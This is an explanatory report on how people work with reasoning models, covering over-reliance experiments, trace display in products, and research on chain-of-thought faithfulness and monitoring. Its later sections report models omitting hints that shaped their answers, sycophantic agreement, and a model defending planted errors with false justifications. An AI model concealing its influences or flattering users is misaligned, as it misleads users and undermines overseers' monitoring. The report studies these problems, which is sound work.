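# Working with Reasoning Models: How the Interaction Between User and Model Changes Risk

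## How a person and a reasoning model work together, and where harm can enter

A reasoning model is a large language model (the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that its developer has trained to write out intermediate text before answering. People use these models for help with software bugs, contracts, symptoms and research questions, often over many messages, and some of the resulting decisions are hard to undo. An error in the output usually does harm only once somebody acts on it, so the risk depends partly on what users ask, how much they read, whether they check the output, and whether they can correct the model when it goes wrong.

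### Traces, summaries and turns

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts the length of this text at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) per response. In one sample response from the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, the model uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail, and then draws on it to compose the answer. A trace may not report what actually produced the answer, and the degree to which it does is called faithfulness. An interface can show a shortened account of the trace, called a reasoning summary, in place of the trace or beside the answer.

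In a conversation, a turn is either the user's message or everything the model produces before the user writes again. Many models can call tools, which are outside programs that search the web, edit files or send messages. Anthropic counts all the reasoning, tool calls and tool results up to the final response as one turn, so a model's turn can be long. A model that takes many such steps with limited supervision is an agent, and its user may have no natural chance to object until it has finished.

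### What the main products show

An interface can show the answer alone, the answer with a reasoning summary, or the answer with the full trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) observe that the leading American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the trace and show what appears to be a shortened version, while DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, shows the full trace.

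According to the companies' documentation in late 2026, no setting in Anthropic's programming interface returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text by default. Users can't reliably get the reasoning by asking the model to recite it in the answer, since Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse. OpenAI also withholds the traces of its hosted models and returns a summary only on request. The cloud company Vercel documents the same option for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does make the full trace available for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Google offers developers "thought summaries", which its *Gemini thinking* defines as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts.

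Developers who build tools on a hosted model, such as one for contract review, decide whether users see a summary of the model's reasoning or none of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT users choose both a model and a thinking level. In company and university workspaces without special medical routing, the Instant setting no longer switches to a higher level automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Google Cloud cautions that Gemini may skip reasoning on some requests even when a developer has switched it on. Someone who sees only the answer often cannot tell whether the model reasoned at length or not at all.

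### From a question to an action

In an invented but ordinary case, a shop owner rents card terminals under a contract that ends on 31 March and renews for another year unless she gives written notice three months beforehand. In mid-December she pastes the renewal clause into a chat window and asks how to cancel. A second clause, many pages later, requires notice to arrive by recorded post to be valid. She does not paste it because she does not know it matters.

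1. **The request.** The error starts here, as an omission. The model could catch it at once by asking for the rest of the contract.
2. **The reasoning.** The model works out the deadline correctly as 31 December. It then writes that an email probably satisfies "written notice", and moves on. The omission has turned into an assumption. A later check within the trace could still expose it. If no check does, every further step builds on it.
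3. **The display.** In a full trace the word "probably" is there to find, somewhere in several pages of text. A summary may keep it or lose it. With the answer alone it has gone.
4. **The answer.** The model advises her to email the supplier by 31 December. The date is right and the method is wrong, and nothing in the wording separates the two.
5. **The reading.** The shop owner can accept the advice, look through the contract, or ask a follow-up question. If she asks whether an email on the 30th would be fine, a model prone to sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) may confirm it. That confirmation now belongs to the conversation, and the model will draw on it in later answers.
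6. **The action.** She sends the email on 30 December. In January the supplier informs her that the contract has renewed. Until she relied on the advice the error cost nothing; afterwards it costs a year's rent.

An agent with access to her mailbox could carry out steps 2 to 6 in one turn, without anyone reading its work in between. This would remove the stage where a person would most easily have caught the mistake.

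Professionals also make mistakes at the fifth step. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. Looking up the cases would have exposed the error, so the episode is a standard example of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output.

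### Why testing the model alone misses the risk

Developers mostly evaluate a model by giving it complete, well-formed problems and scoring its answers. In the shop owner's case, such a test would give the model both clauses. The model would very likely pass, but the test would not cover steps 1, 5 and 6.

The best-known measurement of what falls outside comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person ought to consider. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of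 action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
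| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They did worse at naming conditions, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times higher. The gap between model and user was smaller for choosing a course of action than for naming conditions, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

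In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases (GPT-4o), 67.0% (Llama 3) and 73.2% (Command R+). When Bean and colleagues gave them the whole scenario, each model did so in more than 90% of cases. This first drop, of 18 to 32 percentage points, occurred between what the user knew about the case and what the model replied. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

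A second loss occurred after the model had mentioned the right condition. It was at least as large as the first for two of the models and much larger for Command R+. Part of it may reflect the scoring, which rewards longer lists, since the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants wrote down 1.33. But participants also chose poorly among the suggestions. About 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants would have done nearly as well by picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestion, and some redirected conversations that had gone wrong.

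Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human participants, and neither predicted how well people would do with the models. In the first, they scored the models on 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. In the second, they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the human scores.

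The study by Bean and colleagues shows that a model's score and the score of a person using that model can differ by sixty points, and that much of this gap can arise after the model has given the right information. The figures don't estimate how well people do with today's products, because the data were collected between August and October 2024 and none of the three models was a reasoning model. Bean and colleagues expect newer systems to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit.

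Later work suggests that the user's part still matters with stronger models. *SymptomAI* (2026), which describes a symptom-checking system built on Google's Gemini, reports that Gemini had the correct diagnosis among its top five in 91.5% of 50 tidy written cases, but in only 72.6% of 1,228 free conversations with members of the public. The two sets contain different illnesses, so wording explains only part of the difference, and how much is unknown. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the problem starts before the conversation, when the user has to turn a worry into a description. Doctors do that work when they take a history, and in a classic outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues, the referral letter and history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The consultation paper also describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which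 the advice for borderline cases changed markedly, mostly becoming less urgent, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

The scores of a model tested alone also depend on the design of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that a health chatbot had rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and found that this figure came from only four case descriptions, each in sixteen variants.

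People do not always drag a model's performance down to their own level. In a 2026 trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Trained users may know which details to supply and which suggestions to take seriously, but the trial did not test this. Results for qualified doctors are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the two later trials, doctors with a model outperformed doctors without one, but did not necessarily outperform the model working alone. Accuracy can also improve on average while users make new mistakes because of the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy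 but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians making 736 paired decisions about skin conditions, reports both effects.

### The case for letting users see and steer the reasoning

Participants in the Oxford experiment saw only the model's answers. An obvious remedy for the losses the experiment found is to show people how the model reached its answer and let them intervene. The argument that this makes the collaboration safer than showing only the same model's answer rests on four premises.

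1. **The displayed reasoning tells the reader something about whether the answer is right.** In the shop owner's case, the guess about email must appear in the text that she sees. Where the product shows a summary, the guess has to survive the summarising.
2. **People read it.** She has to open the panel, if it is closed, and get as far as the relevant line.
3. **Readers can tell sound reasoning from unsound.** She must recognise the remark about email as a guess, and she must also leave the correct calculation of the deadline alone. A reader who doubted everything equally would gain nothing.
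4. **They can act on what they find, and the model responds.** She needs a way to stop the model or correct it before the email goes out, and the model must then revise its advice instead of restating it.

The display leads the reader to correct an error only if all four premises hold for that error. If each premise held in four cases out of five, given that the earlier ones held, the reader would correct 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the errors. These numbers are made up, but they show how a display could do well on each premise separately and still leave most errors uncorrected.

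How much the third premise requires depends on what else the reader can consult. Palod and colleagues point out that people who can verify an answer don't need an explanation to judge it. A patient with no medical training has to judge the reasoning from the text alone, but the shop owner has the contract, so it would be enough for one doubtful line in the trace to prompt her to check it.

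## Over-reliance: what it is and how it is measured

To find out whether people can tell a model's sound output from its unsound output, researchers have to look separately at what people do with right answers and with wrong ones. A person can accept every right answer by accepting everything, or avoid every wrong one by rejecting everything, without judging any of the answers.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

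Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. An employee may distrust a tool that her firm requires but follow it anyway, while a colleague who trusts the same tool checks everything out of habit. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on models to save time or reduce their workload. Researchers therefore can't tell from a questionnaire about trust whether someone has accepted a wrong answer.

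Over-reliance is accepting wrong output from a model, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. The same person can do both. Neither definition depends on what caused the user's error. For example, someone who already believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then accepts the same claim from a model is over-relying, but would have been wrong without the model.

To tell whether the model influenced a person's answer or the two just happened to agree, experimenters can ask the person to answer first, then show the model's answer and let them revise their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used this two-step design. The table, adapted from their review, classifies the main outcomes first by the final answer alone, and then by whether the person's answer moved towards the model's.

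| Own first answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on AI |
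| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Ten of the 22 experiments measure over-reliance by the participant's final answer, and ten by the change from the participant's first answer to the final one. Measuring the change gives better evidence of the model's influence, but it requires a first answer, which few people write down before they consult a chatbot. Also, 20 of the experiments tested novices.

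### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. It can separate this ability, called discrimination, from a general willingness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice using two acceptance rates. Here, aR is the share of the model's right answers that a person accepts, and aW is the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Discrimination depends on how far apart the two rates are, and willingness to accept depends on how high they both are.

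If a warning label makes users more suspicious, aR might fall from 90% to 70% and aW from 80% to 60%. A study that counted only accepted errors would show an improvement, but users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and would reject three times as many right answers.

The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime (d′), calculated as z(aR) − z(aW). The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The measure assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of soundness, and that the reader accepts an answer when this impression exceeds a personal threshold. Impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres, wherever the threshold lies. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of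 0, while one who accepts 84% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% would make the result infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI gave its advice as a label or a probability, and it was right 77% of the time. When the advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was right and in 20% where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from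 wrong. In these tasks, they erred mostly by relying too little on the AI.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

With a chatbot, people can err in the other direction. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people at a university laboratory seven puzzles that tempt the solver into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. A control group of 121 worked alone, while the other 238 could open a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short rationale.

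Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The control group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles where they never opened it. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% in the control group, and did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

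Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the researchers' own business school, describes the underlying theory as an account of a third mode of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation. The results are consistent with the label but don't prove it, because the experiment recorded people's answers and not how hard they had thought. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give unaided, so some participants who "followed" it had probably reached the same answer themselves. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the 79.8% figure.

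The two acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.6, not far from the figure for the older tasks. Willingness to accept was very different, partly because the studies counted different cases. Berger and colleagues' rates cover only cases in which the person had already disagreed with the AI, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask for help.

A later experiment in the same series, with 450 people online, shows that people can get better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Roughly half the participants earned money for each question they answered correctly and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed 92.2% of the chatbot's right answers, compared with 87.6% for the other participants, and 57.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 80.0%. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, so they had not simply become more suspicious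 of every answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback, and people outside a laboratory seldom find out within seconds that a chatbot has misled them.

Trust is different from behaviour, but it also predicted behaviour in these experiments. In the first, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

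### How well the person and the model do together

Three more quantities are enough to turn the acceptance rates into a joint result. Let p be the model's accuracy, hR the share of cases in which the person finds the right answer after rejecting a right one, and hW the same share after rejecting a wrong one. Then:

Joint accuracy = p[aR + (1 − aR)hR] + (1 − p)(1 − aW)hW

The first part covers cases in which the model is right and the person either accepts its answer or rejects it but reaches the same answer anyway. The second part covers cases in which the model is wrong and the person rejects its answer, then finds a correct one. Accepted errors, which make up (1 − p)aW of all answers, add nothing to the total.

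The table uses Shaw and Nave's rates of 0.927 and 0.798 and an assumed accuracy of 40% for people who have rejected an answer (hR = hW = 0.4).

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | about 52% | about 91% |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all answers | 40% | 4% |

The person scores about two percentage points higher than the weaker model alone but about four points lower than the stronger one, because the right answers they reject from the stronger model far outnumber the wrong answers they catch. At these rates, the person stops improving on the model once its accuracy passes about 65%. To improve on a model that is right 95% of the time, the person would have to be at least 28.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Shaw and Nave's participants were 2.8 times as likely to do so.

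The 40% is a cautious assumption. Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one about 74% of the time, though they were probably better at the puzzles to begin with. Setting hW to 0.74 raises the joint accuracies only to 55% and 92%. The calculation also assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed as the model improves, but real users might check less once errors become rare.

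### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The formula assumes that people always give an answer, but they can also decline, and a model may make them less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be mistaken for sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

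In one experiment with 310 people, "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% among those who could ask for its advice. In the later experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% among participants with no money at stake. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. The group with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right. It made little difference whether people had asked for the advice. When it appeared on the screen automatically, the share who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

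Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In one experiment that reminded them of this before every question, participants declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time when AI was available. The reported averages imply that people lost about half a cent per question without AI and about six cents with it, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining all six questions.

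Nearly all the advice was wrong, so these experiments show how people treat wrong answers but cannot measure discrimination between right and wrong advice. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when advice is usually right. The researchers also tried several newer models, including GPT-5.5, which were often correct on all but the hardest film question. With these models, many of the lost "I don't know" responses would have become right answers.

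### Measuring reliance over a longer piece of work

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures don't work for tasks like drafting a report with a reasoning model. Puzzles and film questions have one right answer, and a person either accepts or rejects the model's answer. Someone drafting a report may take the model's structure, discard half its facts and rewrite the rest over a dozen messages. One standard measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people abandon their own answer for the model's. Another is the weight of advice, which records how far someone moves towards a suggested number. For example, a person who first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way. Neither measure applies to a paragraph that is partly right, or to advice that shaped the user's question several turns earlier.

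Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing the user's drafts with the final text, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph, and tracking how much the user adopts from turn to turn. They would also record whether people open the sources and ask follow-up questions. For advice without an agreed right answer, they suggest defining over-reliance as relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal. This makes over-reliance on personal advice measurable, but it would also include cases where the advice was good and the user was unlucky.

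Mouse and keyboard activity may also indicate over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity while 77 people used a model based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model's responses, such as false admission prices, and instructed the model to defend them. They divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar segments, and found five patterns that were associated with high or low over-reliance.

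- **Copying.** While planning the trip, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the result. Those with low over-reliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task.** In the summary and the trip, some people with low over-reliance spent time on the instructions before turning to the model. The pattern never appeared among those with high over-reliance.
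- **Looking back.** In the ranking task, people with high over-reliance returned to the model's list for each item. Others read the list once and then did their own ranking.
- **Editing.** In the summary, people with low over-reliance went to particular places and changed them. Those with high over-reliance scrolled through the page and pasted a long passage at the end.
- **Hesitation.** A few people paused for a long time during the ranking task and questioned the model, then accepted its answer anyway.

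The people who hesitated visibly challenged the answer, but the model gave a convincing but false justification. A system that counted follow-up questions as a sign of careful use would have misclassified these people.

These links are correlations, and some patterns rest on a handful of people. In the summary and trip tasks, Liu and colleagues scored people by how many planted errors survived in the finished work, but didn't count how much correct material they kept. Somebody who barely used the model would therefore score as well as somebody who used it heavily and caught its mistakes. Frequent pasting also raises the score almost automatically, since every pasted paragraph can contain an error. The signals may still be useful as a warning to look more closely, but they don't measure how well people tell correct output from incorrect output.

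### When deferring to the model is rational

One objection to this research is that accepting all of a model's answers can be better than reviewing them badly. The joint-accuracy example supports this objection: if a model is right 95% of the time and the person only 40%, accepting everything gives better results. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. In one of the datasets used by Berger and colleagues, the AI was 87% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people working alone were 51% accurate, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice. The film experiments also support the objection, because participants had no way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to make the model fail.

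The objection is right for questions of this kind, where every mistake is equally bad and the person has nothing to consult. It also implies that an accepted error does not by itself prove that a policy is bad, since even the best policy will sometimes accept one. But the policy depends on knowing how accurate the model is, and research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' outputs (UC Irvine, 2025).

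The example also assumes that people who reject an answer have to guess, but often they can look it up. If every rejection led to a check that reliably found the right answer, hR and hW would both be 1. With the same acceptance rates and a model that is right 95% of the time, joint accuracy would then be 96%, and the only loss from rejecting a right answer would be the time spent on the check.

Whether an answer is worth checking depends partly on how much harm an error would do, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. Suppose a check costs £10 and always finds the mistake. If the model is right 95% of the time, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than £200. At 99%, the threshold rises to £1,000. Better models therefore justify fewer checks on routine matters, but there can still be a strong case for checking a contract or a medicine dose. Ibrahim and colleagues expect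 the errors that remain as models improve to be more convincing and harder to detect, so checks may also become less effective.

Errors are also more dangerous when many people share them. Suppose 1,000 people each put the same question to a separate adviser. If the advisers are right 95% of the time and err independently, and people accept wrong answers at Shaw and Nave's rate of about 80%, about 40 people will be misled each time. If all 1,000 consult one model that makes the same mistake for everyone, about 800 people will be misled on one question in 20 and nobody on the rest. The average number misled is the same, but a hospital network or a financial market may not be able to cope with 800 simultaneous mistakes. Asking a colleague who used the same model would not expose the error either. Even an independent human opinion is a limited check, because people and AI systems can get the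 same cases wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, when one person had correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person who had not seen its advice agreed with the first only 47% of the time.

Finally, the model's accuracy on the user's actual problem is what matters. The shop owner with the card terminals left out a clause, so even a model that interprets complete contracts almost perfectly could have misadvised her. Questions of value are different because they depend partly on the user's own judgment. If she asks whether to give up the shop and move closer to her parents, a model can set out the costs, but she has to judge for herself how much she would miss the shop.

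## What a reasoning trace can tell its reader

The case for showing users a model's reasoning depends on the trace helping them judge whether the answer is right. A trace can fail to do this if it leaves out what produced the answer, contains mistakes that didn't affect the answer, or is too long and tangled to follow.

### Four properties that come apart

A trace is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, valid if its steps are correct, legible if a reader can follow it, and diagnostic if it helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Four invented cases show that a trace can have some of these properties and lack others.

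| Case | Faithful | Valid | Legible | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised a theorem and writes a correct proof afterwards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a reader who can check each line |
| The model recommends the supplier the user already likes and cites accurate facts about delivery | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| The model adds up an invoice wrongly and the slip appears in the trace | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
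| The model reasons correctly over forty pages in two languages | Yes | Yes | No | Not for most readers |

A reader can check a proof without knowing how the model arrived at it. For a recommendation, checking that the stated reasons are true is not enough, because the model selected them from many true facts. Suppose a model recommends a supplier and cites accurate facts about its delivery. If the model would have recommended another supplier, citing its lower price, to a user who preferred that one, the facts about delivery are almost no evidence that the first supplier is the better choice.

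A flaw's diagnosticity can be expressed as the ratio of how often flaws appear before wrong answers to how often they appear before right ones. Suppose a reader finds a flaw in 60% of the traces that precede wrong answers and 20% of those that precede right ones. Finding a flaw then triples the odds that the answer is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the odds of an error rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so the probability of an error rises from 10% to 25%. If flaws were equally common before right and wrong answers, finding one would not change that probability, even if the flaw were real.

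### What traces leave out

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by planting an influence whose effect they can measure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains for general readers, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention it. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it.

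Those figures describe two models from early 2025. Young ran a similar test on 12 downloadable reasoning models and found an average disclosure rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, but this doesn't show that it improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion for disclosure was broader. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

How often traces disclosed a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They disclosed information from a supposed break-in to the answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and the model's own earlier answer 35.5%. Opinions and earlier answers accumulate in ordinary conversation, so users may be least likely to see the influences they supply themselves.

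These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. A language model judged whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. When Young instead counted keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A trace that mentions the professor's view and then gives an argument for the same answer can pass the keyword test but fail the language model's stricter one. Still, a bare mention could prompt a user to check.

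In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports a much lower figure. Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025 on questions with misleading hints, and only 20.7% of the step-by-step explanations mentioned the hint without prompting. This figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes replies in which the model ignored the hint, and an explanation can be faithful without mentioning something that didn't affect the answer. In one example, a tag marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right one without mentioning the tag.

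When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission, but the question is leading. In a separate test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Models given such instructions were also less accurate (27.7%, compared with 43.6%) and followed misleading hints more often (53.2%, compared with 29.5%). Mehta relied on keyword matching without human checks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, asking a model to list its influences looks like a poor substitute for a faithful trace.

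An omission can also mean that a trace is incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by generating 128 traces for each question. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would disclose a professor's hint was close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and for other kinds of hint the extra traces made little difference. A user normally sees only one trace, so a disclosure in another doesn't help them. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case no single sentence would look wrong.

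### Why hard tasks leave more in the trace

The hints in these experiments were easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Researchers who are more optimistic about traces argue that long calculations are different because of how the models are built.

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many serial steps, each depending on the one before, a model can perform before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that the network's depth caps the number of serial steps a model can perform without writing, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises the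 cap to T. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on how long a computation Google's Gemma 3 models can carry out without readable intermediate steps.

Experimental results match the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found that small transformers solved algebraic problems of every tested length when they could write out their steps, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased those steps. Larger open-weight reasoning models also returned to their baseline performance without the trace.

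The strongest evidence about faithfulness on hard tasks is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. Some clues took work to decipher, such as an email exchange that contained a brainteaser and gave the answer as the brainteaser's solution plus four. In 21,272 responses where the model could not have used the clue without written steps, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

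Under METR's lenient definition, a trace that showed the calculation passed even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. Such a trace may be enough for someone checking the calculation, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the numbers came from. Because the models often ignored the clues, METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues, and this prompt may have made them write about the clues more. The results also suggest that automated monitors can often detect from an incomplete trace that a model used a clue.

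*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when they followed hints that required calculation, they usually wrote the calculation out. Models differ in which tasks they need written steps for. Most of those tested needed them to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they may therefore do more work that leaves no record in the trace. Outside researchers normally see only summaries of closed models' traces, so a hint missing from the visible text could still have been mentioned in the full trace.

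The argument from difficulty gives limited reassurance to the shop owner with the card terminals. The model could assume that an email counts as written notice without writing that down, because the assumption takes no calculation. A tax calculation with thirty dependent steps would probably give her much more to check in the trace.

### The case against reading traces as thinking

*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) accepts that writing intermediate text improves a model's answers, but argues that users should not read this text as an account of thinking. Developers typically reward correct final answers and ignore the text before them, so training does not push the model to make that text valid or meaningful to a reader. Words like "hmm" and "aha" resemble human scratch work because the model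 learned from human writing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced traces that mixed English and Chinese, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, retraining it to write readable English made its answers less accurate. They recommend checking the solution itself.

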